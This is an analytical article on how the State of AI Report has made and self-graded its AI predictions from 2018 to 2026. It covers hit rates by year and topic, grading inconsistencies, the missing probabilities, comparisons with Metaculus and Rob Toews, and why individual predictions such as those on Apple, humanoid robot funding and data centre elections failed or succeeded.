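# The State of AI Report's predictions and how it grades them, 2018 to 2026

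## How the report makes and grades its predictions

By October 2026 the State of AI Report had graded 69 of its own predictions about artificial intelligence, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, according to the tally on its website. The report is a free slide deck that has come out every year since June 2018. It covers AI research, industry, politics and, in recent years, safety. Earlier editions run from 114 pages (2022) to 313 (2025), according to the index in Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report*, and the ninth, which came out on 8 October 2026, has 244.

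Nathan Benaich, who founded the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, has worked on every edition. Ian Hogarth, an angel investor (someone who puts their own money into very young companies), co-wrote the first five. Since 2023 Benaich has been the only named author, and a team at his firm helps produce the deck, according to his *Full Reference for LLMs*, a summary of the website meant for language models.

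Benaich and Hogarth have both owned stakes in companies they write about, and they disclose this. *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2020) lists six of Hogarth's investments and eight companies in which Benaich and his firm hold shares. It also cites two of Hogarth's six, Chorus.ai and ComplyAdvantage, as evidence that an earlier prediction had come true. The prediction was that new start-ups in natural language processing (software that works with human language) would together raise over $100 million in twelve months. The report names eleven companies that had raised $720 million in total, or $625 million without Hogarth's two, so the prediction would have come true without them. One of Benaich's holdings, the chip designer Graphcore, was among five firms named in a 2021 prediction that a large company would buy at least one of them. None had been bought a year later, and Benaich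 and Hogarth marked the prediction wrong.

Disclosure has continued since Hogarth left. In the robotics and biology discussions of *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) names Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs, Odyssey and Profluent as his own investments. A review of the previous year's edition, *The Year AI Went Industrial*, described the conflicts he acknowledged there as "unspecified". On its *About the State of AI* page, the publisher calls the report independent and contrasts it with vendor-sponsored ones. No AI company sponsors the report, although its author owns parts of some AI companies.

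### From prediction to scorecard

Each deck ends with predictions. In 2020 they filled one slide, headed "8 predictions for the next 12 months", which gave each prediction one sentence and no supporting argument. The grades appear near the front of the next deck, on a scorecard slide with three columns for a shortened version of the prediction, a grade of "Yes", "Sort of" or "No", and a line of evidence. The website has since collected all the grades on one page, where they are called "hit", "partial" and "miss". The page also includes the longer original wording of the predictions and a downloadable file.

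The table shows how many predictions each edition contains and how long the authors waited before grading them. The last column is the number of days between one publication date and the next.

| Edition | Published | Predictions | Days to the next edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29 June 2018 | 8 | 364 |
| 2019 | 28 June 2019 | 6 | 461 |
| 2020 | 1 October 2020 | 8 | 376 |
| 2021 | 12 October 2021 | 8 | 364 |
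| 2022 | 11 October 2022 | 9 | 366 |
| 2023 | 12 October 2023 | 10 | 364 |
| 2024 | 10 October 2024 | 10 | 364 |
| 2025 | 9 October 2025 | 10 | 364 |
| 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 9 | open |

### One prediction from start to finish

In June 2019 the State of AI Report predicted that self-driving technology would remain largely at the research stage, and that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019. To show how short a distance this was, the report noted that 1,000 ordinary drivers in California cover it in a year.

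About fifteen months later, in the 2020 deck's scorecard, Hogarth and Benaich kept the mileage but dropped the sentence about the research stage. They graded the prediction "Yes", citing 1.45 million miles for Waymo, 831,000 for Cruise and 108,000 for Baidu.

Those figures almost certainly cover California alone. The scorecard does not give a region, but the deck later covers self-driving mileage under a headline about California. It gives the distance each company drove per "disengagement", the moment when a human has to take over from the software, and includes a caveat that not every US state reports this measure. Baidu drove 18,050 miles per disengagement. Six disengagements would make 108,300 miles, which matches the scorecard's total for Baidu, as one would expect if both numbers came from the same California filing. Waymo's numbers also fit, with about 110 disengagements.

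Neither the deck nor the website has mileage totals for all states, let alone for the world, so it is unclear whether the "Yes" would survive a full count. Waymo would have needed another 13.5 million miles outside California to break the prediction. Although that is more than nine times what it drove inside the state, nothing on the slide rules it out. The prediction also covered every self-driving company. The deck puts the number of companies with permits to test in California at 66, but the scorecard has figures for only three.

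The verdict also depends on what counts as a self-driving car company. The same deck has a slide on Tesla's "consumer-first approach to self-driving", with hundreds of thousands of cars on the road that have its Autopilot driver-assistance system. A fleet of 200,000 such cars would pass 15 million miles after 75 miles each, so if driver assistance counts, the prediction very probably failed. The sentence about the research stage suggests that the prediction was about test fleets, which makes the narrower reading more natural, but the scorecard omits that sentence. The verdict is probably right, but the evidence printed beside it doesn't establish that.

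### The rules on the website

Under the rules now on the State of AI Report's accuracy page, every prediction should contain "a named event, a threshold, a deadline" and be checkable within about a year. Each verdict comes with a one-line justification. The publisher promises never to edit a prediction's wording after publication or quietly revise a verdict, although, according to a note on the scorecard, the 2024 deck broadened one prediction from 2023. Readers can see the wording, verdict and justification side by side on another page, *AI predictions for 2027*.

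The authors grade their own predictions, and no outside panel settles doubtful cases. On the accuracy page, they acknowledge that grading takes judgment and that "we do it ourselves", and they advise readers to treat predictions graded as partial with suspicion. As a safeguard, they publish their justifications, so readers can dispute any grade they think is too generous. In a case like the self-driving one, though, a reader would first have to find the missing mileage.

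The site defines only one of its three verdicts, the partial. A partial is a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition, because the event was the wrong size, a different actor brought about the trend, or the outcome fell just short of a threshold. An example of the last case is a 2019 prediction that a quantum computing breakthrough at Google would trigger at least five new start-ups in quantum machine learning. Google had its breakthrough, but the authors could name only four start-ups and graded themselves "Sort of".

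The site does not define hits or misses. Presumably a hit meets every condition, and a miss gets the direction wrong or falls well short. The site also has no rule for how far short a prediction must fall to be a miss rather than a partial. Partials are also counted inconsistently. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025*, a launch post in the firm's newsletter, gave the year's score as "5/10", which counted only the hits. One of the website's two accuracy figures gives half credit for partials, so the same ten predictions earn six points.

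### How long a year is

Most editions have appeared within two days of the previous one's anniversary, and the 2020 predictions got only eleven extra days. But the six predictions of 2019 had about fifteen months to come true, because the report moved from June to October in 2020. (The 2020 deck dates the 2019 edition to 26 June, two days earlier than the website does.) The extra time could have affected the grade for the prediction about language start-ups, whose wording allowed twelve months, because the scorecard does not date the funding rounds. However, the slide shows more than seven times the required sum, so the grade would change only if a large share of the money came from late rounds.

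A more persistent problem is that some predictions have deadlines that do not match the October grading. The mileage prediction ran to the end of 2019. The report published it halfway through that year, making it a six-month forecast, and graded it nine months after the year ended. Other deadlines fall after the grading. In October 2025 Benaich predicted that local opposition to data centers would sway certain American elections in November 2026, but the scorecard appeared that October. It graded the prediction as partial because the opposition had become a campaign issue but its effect on the results was still unknown.

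The same thing had happened in October 2024 to a 2023 prediction that regulators or others would investigate a generative AI media company over misuse in the 2024 US election campaign. The justification was "Not yet, but there's still time", and the verdict was again a partial. The site has a label for open predictions but uses it only for the newest set. Once the next deck is out, the site grades every earlier prediction as a hit, a partial or a miss, even if its deadline is still a month away. Neither partial quite fits the site's definition, which covers conditions that failed, not conditions nobody could check yet.

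### No probabilities

None of the 78 predictions comes with a probability. The 2020 report predicted that NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, but the record doesn't show whether the authors thought this was nearly certain or only a little likelier than not.

Without percentages attached to the predictions, the verdicts can't be used to test calibration. Forecasters often run this test on themselves by checking whether about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance happened. A miss on a long shot also counts the same as a miss on a sure thing, and the authors can't show that they knew which predictions were long shots. Visitors to the website can vote on the open predictions, but the votes measure readers' beliefs rather than Benaich's confidence when he wrote the predictions.

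### What is open for 2027

Nine predictions from the 2026 edition await grading, and they vary a great deal in how easy that will be.

One prediction is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule that assigns liability for purchases made by AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. This nearly meets the standard on the website. It specifies two companies and a kind of document, and card networks have to tell banks and merchants about their rules. People may disagree about whether a rule that covers agents without mentioning them counts, but two people with the same evidence would usually reach the same verdict.

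Another prediction is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, without an upgrade to the underlying model. Benaich calls this "a practical measure of continual learning", meaning whether a system keeps improving from experience after training. The prediction sets a threshold and a period but no starting failure rate, so a fall from 40% to 20% would satisfy it, and so would a fall from 2% to 1%. It also doesn't specify who has to measure the rate, so a company's blog post about its own product might be enough. Since only one agent has to meet the threshold, a single favorable result among hundreds of products would make the prediction correct.

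The last of the nine predictions reads, in full, "AGI 2027." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do, though researchers and companies define it differently. The State of AI Report page lists the prediction under research, without criteria. The Korean developer forum PyTorchKR put it in the headline of its *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), while Benaich commented on three other predictions in his launch essay.

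It is hard to say what would make this prediction a hit. A laboratory might announce that it has built AGI, and other laboratories might disagree. A model might pass some test that Benaich has in mind but has not named. The prediction is two words without a verb, so it could mean that AGI will arrive during 2027, that it will arrive by the end of 2027, or only that people will start to use the term in earnest that year. If the next edition comes out on its usual date, Benaich will have to choose among these readings in October 2027, almost three months before the year ends.

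## The record in numbers

The table sorts the authors' 69 verdicts by the year the predictions came out. The counts are from the accuracy page on the State of AI Report's website. That page gives only the half-credit rate for each year, so the strict rates are calculated from the counts.

| Edition | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | Half-credit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
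| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| Total | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

Almost a fifth of the verdicts are partials, so the overall success rate depends a good deal on how much a partial counts. The rate is 48% if a partial counts as a miss, 57% if it counts as half a hit, and 67% if it counts as a full hit.

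In July 2026, before the latest ten verdicts, the publisher was using two of these rules at once. The record was then 31 hits, 8 partials and 20 misses. The scorecard on the State of AI Report's website showed "66% with partial credit", or 39 out of 59, which counted every partial as a full hit. The accuracy page showed 59% for the same predictions because it counted each partial as half a hit. Someone who saw only the scorecard could easily have assumed that it, too, counted partials as less than full hits.

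The October 2026 verdicts lowered the strict rate from 53% to 48% and the half-credit rate from 59% to 57%, but raised the full-credit rate from 66% to 67%.

### Good years and bad years

Each year has too few predictions to read a trend into the weak start in 2018, the peak in 2019 or the sharp fall in 2025. The 2019 rate of 75% comes from six predictions, and it would have been 58% if one of the four hits had been a miss.

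Even the total of 33 hits in 69 is quite uncertain as a measure of skill. If every prediction had the same chance of coming true, independently of the rest, the 95% confidence interval for that chance (roughly, the range of values that fit the result reasonably well) would run from about 36% to 59%. For a single edition with five hits in ten, it would run from 24% to 76%, which covers every strict rate in the table except the 20% of 2025. The eight yearly rates differ from one another slightly less than they usually would by luck alone (the chi-square statistic is 5.3, compared with an average of 7 under luck alone).

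The low 2025 result could be chance. A forecaster with a steady 48% chance of being right on each prediction would get two or fewer out of ten about 7% of the time. Over eight editions, the chance that at least one would have a strict rate of 20% or less is about 40%.

The fall is also entirely due to partials replacing hits. There were three misses in 2025, as in each of the previous three editions. If partials counted as hits, each year's predictions from 2023 to 2025 would have scored 70%.

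Benaich names the two hits in the launch essay for the 2026 edition: American labs returned to open models partly to please the US administration, and a Chinese lab topped a major leaderboard. Most of the other predictions met some of their conditions but not all. For example, a prediction about AI making scientific discoveries was partial because there was progress but no agreement that the systems had worked autonomously from start to finish.

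A change in grading may explain some of the drop. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on the latest predictions, the 2026 edition explicitly requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, not just the easiest. If earlier editions were more lenient about this, the drop is at least partly due to stricter grading of the 2025 predictions.

### Results by topic

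The topic table on the accuracy page stops at the 2024 edition and covers 57 predictions rather than 59, because it leaves out the only one labelled "talent" (a hit) and the only one labelled "tools" (a miss). The figures below cover all 69 predictions, using the scorecard's topic labels.

| Topic | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | Half-credit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
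| Research | 18 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 56% | 64% |
| Industry | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 64% | 68% |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| Policy | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 43% | 64% |
| Geopolitics | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 29% | 43% |
| Media | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 40% | 50% |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 63% |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 25% | 38% |
| Biology | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| Talent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
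| Tools | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

The State of AI Report concluded from the older figures that it could predict technical progress and the behavior of AI companies better than acquisitions, investments and political decisions. The full list still shows the same pattern, with hits on 17 of 29 predictions about research and industry, compared with 6 of 19 about hardware, geopolitics and investment.

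The gap is only weak evidence, though, because a difference this large would turn up by chance about one time in fifteen, and the dividing line was drawn after the results were known. Policy doesn't fit the pattern very well. Its strict rate is below average, but only one of its seven predictions was a miss, and with half credit it does as well as research.

### The best calls

The State of AI Report's page *The Calls We Got Right* lists eleven successes, one of which, the data center backlash, is officially graded as a partial. Three of the others are good examples of how much, or how little, could have been predicted.

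On 1 October 2020, Hogarth and Benaich predicted that attention-based neural networks would move from language to computer vision and achieve the best results there. Attention lets a network weigh each part of its input against all the others. The transformer, a design built around attention, already dominated language processing. Later that month, Google's Vision Transformer paper showed that a transformer could match or beat the leading convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier.

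The move into vision had already started. In May 2020, Facebook researchers had published DETR, which used a transformer to find objects in photographs, and in June OpenAI had applied one to images. Anyone who followed the research could see the direction, though it was much less clear that transformers would outperform other methods. But a result that appears within weeks of a prediction must have been nearly finished when the prediction was written, and a specialist with contacts in the laboratory might have known about it.

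The State of AI Report 2022, published on 11 October, predicted that one of the five largest American technology companies would invest more than $1 billion in a company working on AGI or open-source AI. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, so the most likely investor and recipient were both fairly obvious. One deal of about that size in a little over three years suggests, very crudely, a chance of about one in four for any given year. The report was right about the timing, and it made the prediction seven weeks before the release of ChatGPT made such investments popular.

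The 2024 prediction was arguably the most difficult, and the publisher agrees. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. On 10 October, Benaich predicted that an open-source alternative would surpass it on a range of reasoning benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, did so just over three months later, with higher reported scores on two mathematics tests and one programming test.

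There were signs of this as well. Benaich's *Full Reference for LLMs* lists the convergence of the leading labs and the fading advantage of proprietary models among the 2024 edition's findings. But Rob Toews, a partner at the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, had predicted that the best closed models would stay meaningfully ahead of the best open ones during 2024. At the end of the year, Toews (2024) marked that prediction right in *How Accurate Were Our 2024 AI Predictions?*, citing o1, though he acknowledged that at least one open model, from Alibaba, already appeared to rival it. He had also argued a year earlier that it is easier to catch up with a leading lab than to lead. The reasoning behind Benaich's prediction was therefore already public, but Toews, who shared it, reached the opposite conclusion.

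### Why difficulty matters

A hit rate is very weak evidence of skill unless one knows how likely the predictions were to come true anyway. A forecaster who gets nine out of ten near-certainties right is less impressive than one who gets four out of ten right when each had a one-in-ten chance.

The State of AI Report's accuracy page argues that "the honest benchmark is not a coin flip", because most of the report's predictions concern events with a low base rate, such as a particular acquisition collapsing or a particular benchmark falling within twelve months. If the predictions had an average chance of 20%, about 14 of the 69 would be expected to come true, and 33 hits would be very unlikely to be luck. If the average chance were 50%, the expected number would be 34 or 35, and 33 would be ordinary. The report doesn't publish base rates for its predictions, so the argument depends on the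 reader's impression of how hard they were.

Impressions of this kind are not very reliable. When the 2025 predictions came out, *The Year AI Went Industrial* said they "mostly seem like matters of course", citing three: AI agents would account for more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales, a film made with AI would draw a large audience, and opposition to data centers would sway state elections. None of the three was graded a hit. People probably misjudge predictions that came true more often, because these tend to look obvious afterwards.

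One group of predictions does look easy on its face. On the same accuracy page, the authors write that predicting that nothing unusual happens "would score well and say nothing". Five of their own predictions are more or less of this type:

- deep learning remains the dominant approach in AI research
- self-driving cars remain largely in research and development
- NVIDIA does not complete its purchase of Arm
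- global AI governance does not get beyond voluntary commitments
- NVIDIA's competitors make no real dent in its position

These no-change predictions produced four hits, one partial and no misses. The other 64 produced 29 hits, 12 partials and 23 misses, a strict rate of 45% and a half-credit rate of 55%. The no-change predictions scored well, as the authors said they would, but there are too few of them to have inflated the overall record much.

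The Arm prediction was even safer than it looks, at least as a one-year forecast. NVIDIA and Arm's owner, SoftBank, had announced the $40 billion deal on 13 September 2020, eighteen days before the prediction. According to the press release from Arm (2020), they expected to complete it in about 18 months, once regulators in Britain, China, the European Union and the United States had approved it. On that schedule, the deal would have closed around March 2022, after the next State of AI Report was due to grade the prediction in October 2021.

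In October 2021, the State of AI Report predicted that NVIDIA "does not end up completing" its purchase of Arm. It set no time limit, which made the prediction bolder. The prediction was risky because most large mergers go through once announced, and nobody could have known then how this one would end. It proved correct when the deal collapsed in February 2022.

### What outside forecasters expected

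Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts, provides an independent estimate of how difficult the 2020 predictions were. It asked its users how many of the eight predictions the State of AI Report would judge true a year later. Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) records 31 participants, a median forecast of 4.0 with quartiles at 3.0 and 4.95, and a result of 5.

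The authors got one more prediction right than the crowd expected. Eight coin flips would give five or more heads over a third of the time, so this is hardly evidence of special foresight. The crowd's median forecast implies an average chance of about 50% for each prediction, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that most of the predictions concern unlikely events, at least for that edition.

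The question opened on 10 November 2020, almost six weeks after the report came out, and people could keep forecasting until 31 December. By then they already knew some of the outcomes. The Vision Transformer paper, for instance, had appeared before the question opened. Early news mostly raises forecasts, because a prediction can come true in the first month but can't fail until the year is over. A forecast made on 1 October might well have been lower than 4. The users were also predicting the report's verdicts rather than the events, so some may have allowed for generous grading.

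The result also helps date the Arm verdict. Metaculus resolved the question at five on 12 October 2021, the day the next edition came out, and the report's website still lists five hits for 2020. Unless two verdicts have since changed in opposite directions, the State of AI Report had already counted Arm as a hit four months before the deal collapsed.

### What probabilities would add

If the authors had given a probability with each prediction, readers could calculate a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. For each prediction, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares:

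Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25.

If only the 33 hits count as having come true, a forecaster who gave each of the State of AI Report's 69 predictions a 48% chance would score about 0.25. Each hit would add 0.52² and each of the other 36 predictions would add 0.48², and the score is the average over all 69. A forecaster who gave every prediction a 90% chance would score about 0.43, because each hit would add 0.01 and each of the others 0.81. A forecaster who gave 80% to every prediction that came true and 20% to every one that didn't would score 0.04.

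Three very different forecasters could have the same record of 33 out of 69 in the State of AI Report's format. One is cautious but can't tell the good predictions from the bad ones, another is badly overconfident, and the third is excellent.

### A comparison with Rob Toews

The closest comparison is probably Toews, another venture capitalist who publishes ten AI predictions a year (in *Forbes*) and grades them in public. Toews (2023), in *How Accurate Were Our 2023 AI Predictions?*, counted eight right and two wrong. The 2024 score was six right and four wrong, and Toews (2025), in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, reported five right and five wrong. The total is 19 right out of 30, or 63%. The State of AI Report's 2022 to 2024 editions, which cover roughly the same period, have 15 hits in 29 predictions, or 52%, which rises to 60% with half credit.

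With so few predictions, the difference could easily be luck. The lists also differ in difficulty. Many of Toews's successful predictions had no threshold, so it would have been hard to get everyone to agree that they had failed. For example, he predicted that GPT-4 would be "a big deal", that "LLMOps" would become a trendy term, and that there would be "major progress" on AI systems that build better AI systems.

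Unlike the State of AI Report, Toews has no partial verdict. One of Toews's 2025 predictions was that robotaxis would win at least a tenth of the ride-hailing market in five or more major American cities. They reached that share in three cities, and got to 8% in Austin and 6% in Atlanta. The State of AI Report counts a threshold "approached but not crossed" as a partial, so Benaich might have given this prediction half a point. Toews wrote "Close, but not quite!" and marked it wrong.

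## Which predictions failed, and why

On its accuracy page, the State of AI Report attributes its misses to "Timing, more than direction", meaning that the authors usually saw what was coming but expected it too soon. This explanation fits only the predictions that eventually came true. Ten of the 23 misses did, though for one of them the only evidence is the authors' word. Five others have not come true. One had the right trend but the wrong company, one misjudged investors, and three named thresholds that had not been reached or novelties that had not appeared by October 2026. The remaining eight are hard to settle either way.

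### Too early

| Edition | Prediction | When it came true | Time after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers becomes part of the US-China trade war | May 2020 | 2 years |
| 2018 | A drug found with machine learning gets positive trial results | 2024 | 6 years |
| 2019 | A major AI company substantially changes its governance | October 2025 at the latest | 6 years |
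| 2020 | Chinese and European defense AI start-ups raise over $100 million | November 2021 | 13 months |
| 2021 | ASML is worth $500 billion | January 2026 | 4 years |
| 2021 | Anthropic becomes a third pole of AGI research | March 2024, arguably | 2 years 5 months |
| 2021 | A large company buys one of five AI chip start-ups | July 2024 | 2 years 9 months |
| 2022 | A prominent chip start-up closes or sells for under half its last valuation | July 2024 | 21 months |
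| 2023 | A group spends over $1 billion training one model | No date given | Unknown |
| 2023 | Financial institutions lend against AI chips | May 2024 | 7 months |

Some of these predictions were closer to correct than the State of AI Report acknowledges. The report says the chip prediction came true in 2022, when chips had become the center of American export controls. But in May 2020 the US had already moved to cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from chips that Taiwan's TSMC made with American technology. The defense prediction missed its deadline by about a month. Helsing, a German start-up, passed the threshold by itself when it raised €102.5 million in November 2021, although one company is hardly the "wave" that the report had predicted.

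One of the mergers among chip start-ups did close, although the State of AI Report also says they "never closed". SoftBank, Arm's owner, bought Graphcore in July 2024 for reportedly about $600 million, less than a quarter of its 2020 valuation. The sale satisfied the main condition of two predictions the report had marked wrong.

Timing is a weaker explanation for the failed prediction about ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for printing advanced chips. ASML was worth about $165 billion when the State of AI Report graded the prediction, roughly half what it had been worth a year earlier. It eventually passed $500 billion, but its value fell during the year in which the report had predicted a rise.

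Anthropic was less than a year old when the State of AI Report predicted that it would publish work on the level of GPT or AlphaGo. Its Claude 3 Opus model outscored OpenAI's GPT-4 on several standard tests in March 2024, and Benaich now describes the frontier as a three-lab race in which Anthropic leads one of the main indexes. He also lists Insilico's rentosertib, a lung drug that did well in a mid-stage trial in 2024, among the drugs now recruiting for final-stage trials. The governance prediction had come true by the time OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and possibly earlier.

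The billion-dollar training run is on the list only because the State of AI Report says events overtook its prediction. The report names no model, date or source, and AI companies rarely disclose what a single run cost. The prediction about lending may belong on a different list, because lenders led by Blackstone agreed to lend the chip-rental company CoreWeave $7.5 billion five months before the report graded the prediction a miss.

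Among the nine predictions with a date, the median wait was almost two and a half years, though the forecasts were supposed to cover only one year. Being early is also a weak excuse in a field growing this fast, since most predictions that some sum will pass a threshold eventually come true. The authors more or less agree, writing that a one-year clock "punishes calls that are early, and it should".

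Of the eight unsettled misses, three are worded too vaguely for anyone to say when, if ever, they came true: a "major breakthrough" by Facebook in virtual reality, self-improving agents that "crush" the previous best results, and "break-out status" for a game built around generative AI. Another was that JAX, a programming framework, would reach 5% of new code repositories as measured by Papers with Code, a website that closed in 2025. The prediction that American and Chinese companies would spend $5 billion on European machine learning companies means little without its deadline, because the total spent can only increase over time.

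The last three predictions were that a rich country's government would block the sale of a leading machine learning company, that an elected politician would back regulating AGI labs like biosafety labs, and that DeepMind would train a much larger successor to Gato, its general-purpose agent. Settling them would require going through years of merger rulings, politicians' speeches and unpublished models. Even if all eight eventually came true, timing couldn't explain the other five misses.

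### The wrong company

In October 2024 Benaich predicted that strong results from Apple's research would speed up the move to personal AI that runs on people's own devices. This was reasonable enough, since Apple had published credible work on small, efficient models, designed its own chips, and had two billion devices in use. But its Apple Intelligence features disappointed, and the rebuilt Siri assistant was delayed to 2026. According to the State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple*, Apple turned to Google in January 2026 for the model behind Siri, a custom version of Gemini that costs Apple about $1 billion a year.

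The State of AI Report attributes the error to treating research papers as evidence that Apple could ship a good assistant. It still counts the trend toward on-device AI as correct, because small open models and new chips advanced it without Apple's help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, runs on a consumer machine with 16 GB of memory.

The State of AI Report may have graded itself too leniently here. The Gemini model behind Siri has 1.2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and runs in Apple's data centers, not on the phone. The report acknowledges that the intelligence people wanted from an assistant still needed models that large. On-device AI did improve, but the important part of the work done by Siri, the best-known phone assistant, moved off the device.

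### The wrong guess about investors

The humanoid robot prediction was wrong about the direction of investment, not the timing. Benaich expected investment to decline in the year after October 2024 as companies struggled to find customers. Instead it rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. Figure, an American robot maker, raised over $1 billion of that in one round, at a valuation of $39 billion, up from $2.6 billion nineteen months earlier. Without that round, the 2025 total would still have been about $2 billion.

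*Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* explains that the State of AI Report expected investors to wait for proof of demand. Instead, they invested for a chance to profit if the models behind chatbots turned robots into a platform for many uses. The article concludes that the report underrated "narrative gravity", the pull of a good story on capital.

This explanation is a bit thin. Narrative gravity has no measure, so it would not have helped anyone in 2024 distinguish robots from a fashionable category that was about to lose its funding. It's also surprising that a venture capitalist overlooked it, since part of the job is guessing what other investors will fund.

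It is still unclear whether the robots will be profitable. The State of AI Report says that its doubts about deployment may yet prove right, and it is tracking whether customers renew contracts, how much they use the robots and how often people have to step in. The report is right to separate this from the question of funding. But the prediction was about funding, so it would still be wrong even if many robotics companies went bankrupt in a few years.

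### Thresholds and novelties

Three of the 2025 predictions described things that were new or nearly new, and gave them a year to become large.

One failed prediction was that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases made by AI agents, while advertising spending on agents reached $5 billion. The closest thing to evidence on the State of AI Report's scorecard is that the founder of Instinct, an agent start-up, claimed roughly $1 billion a year in transactions, but that figure doesn't show what share of any retailer's online sales came from agents.

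Benaich also predicted that the year's most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch would be a real-time generative video game, in which AI creates the world while people play. None of the five most-watched games from January to September 2026 was of this kind. They included League of Legends and Counter-Strike, and the newest of the five franchises, Valorant, dates from 2020. A year earlier, Benaich had predicted only that a game built around generative AI would break out. He graded that prediction "Not yet", then made this much harder version of it.

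The third was that "AI neutrality" would emerge as a foreign policy doctrine among countries that could not build their own AI. Neutral AI hubs attracted some discussion, but the State of AI Report found no government that had adopted such a doctrine. All three predictions are only fourteen months old, so some may still come true late.

### Two events in one prediction

The retail prediction required both a sales share and an advertising total. Benaich (2025) acknowledges in *State of AI Report 2025* that several other predictions from that year similarly paired a technical change with a market, political or institutional consequence.

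Each added condition lowers the odds. The chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If two independent events each have a 60% chance, the chance of both is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so a forecaster can believe that each will probably happen and still have good reason to bet that they won't both happen. A third such event lowers the chance to 22%. The combined chance is higher when events tend to happen together. If the first has a 60% chance and the second has a 90% chance once the first has happened, the chance of both is 54%. But the combined chance can never be higher than that of the less likely event, even though an extra detail often makes a story sound more believable.

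In October 2025 Benaich predicted that President Trump would issue an executive order to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump signed an order two months later. But the order had to rely on indirect methods because it lacked explicit authority from Congress to override state law, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Secretary to list "onerous" state laws. States continued to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

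For the rest of the prediction to come true, a case had to go through the lower courts to the Supreme Court and be decided against the administration, all in about ten months. If, for illustration, the order had a 60% chance, a Supreme Court ruling in time had a 10% chance, and a ruling against Trump had a 60% chance, the chance of all three would be under 4%.

Assuming independence is probably too generous here. Careful lawyers draft an order to survive in court, and an order that mostly tells officials to sue gives judges little to strike down. Test cases can also disappear when a state repeals the law being challenged. In July 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as the center of the federal challenge, but Colorado had already repealed it.

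The State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* called the prediction's wording "two-part and strict" and said the prediction would be a miss if the lawsuits did not reach the Court in time. The report later graded it as a partial, in October 2026.

### What the November vote showed

The data center prediction also had two parts: opposition to data centers would take the United States by storm, and it would sway "certain midterm/gubernatorial elections in 2026". The State of AI Report graded it as a partial on 8 October, less than four weeks before those elections.

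The results on 3 November leave little doubt about the first part of the prediction. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 local measures about data centers in ten states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 support stronger rules.

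It is harder to show that the issue changed who won. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers played a major or crucial part in how they voted for Congress. But in a TrueDot survey that OpenAI paid for, only 3% named data centers as their most important issue.

TrueDot also ran an experiment that helps explain the gap. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes. As Lundry points out, many people will say an issue had some influence on their vote unless they have an easy way to say it had none.

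The issue also didn't divide the parties neatly. Most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats, but most Republicans opposed one too and still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) suggests this is because Republicans had also turned against data centers, so Democrats had less to gain from attacking the projects. Another possible reason is that Democrats in difficult races were more likely to campaign on the issue.

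Still, the prediction requires an effect in only "certain" elections, and the midterms included hundreds of races. In a race decided by one point, just over half a percent of voters switching sides would change the result. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat by about five points after calling his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio", so the issue would have had to switch about 2.5% of voters to decide that race. Data centers probably decided a close race somewhere, which would make the prediction correct, but nobody can yet prove which one.

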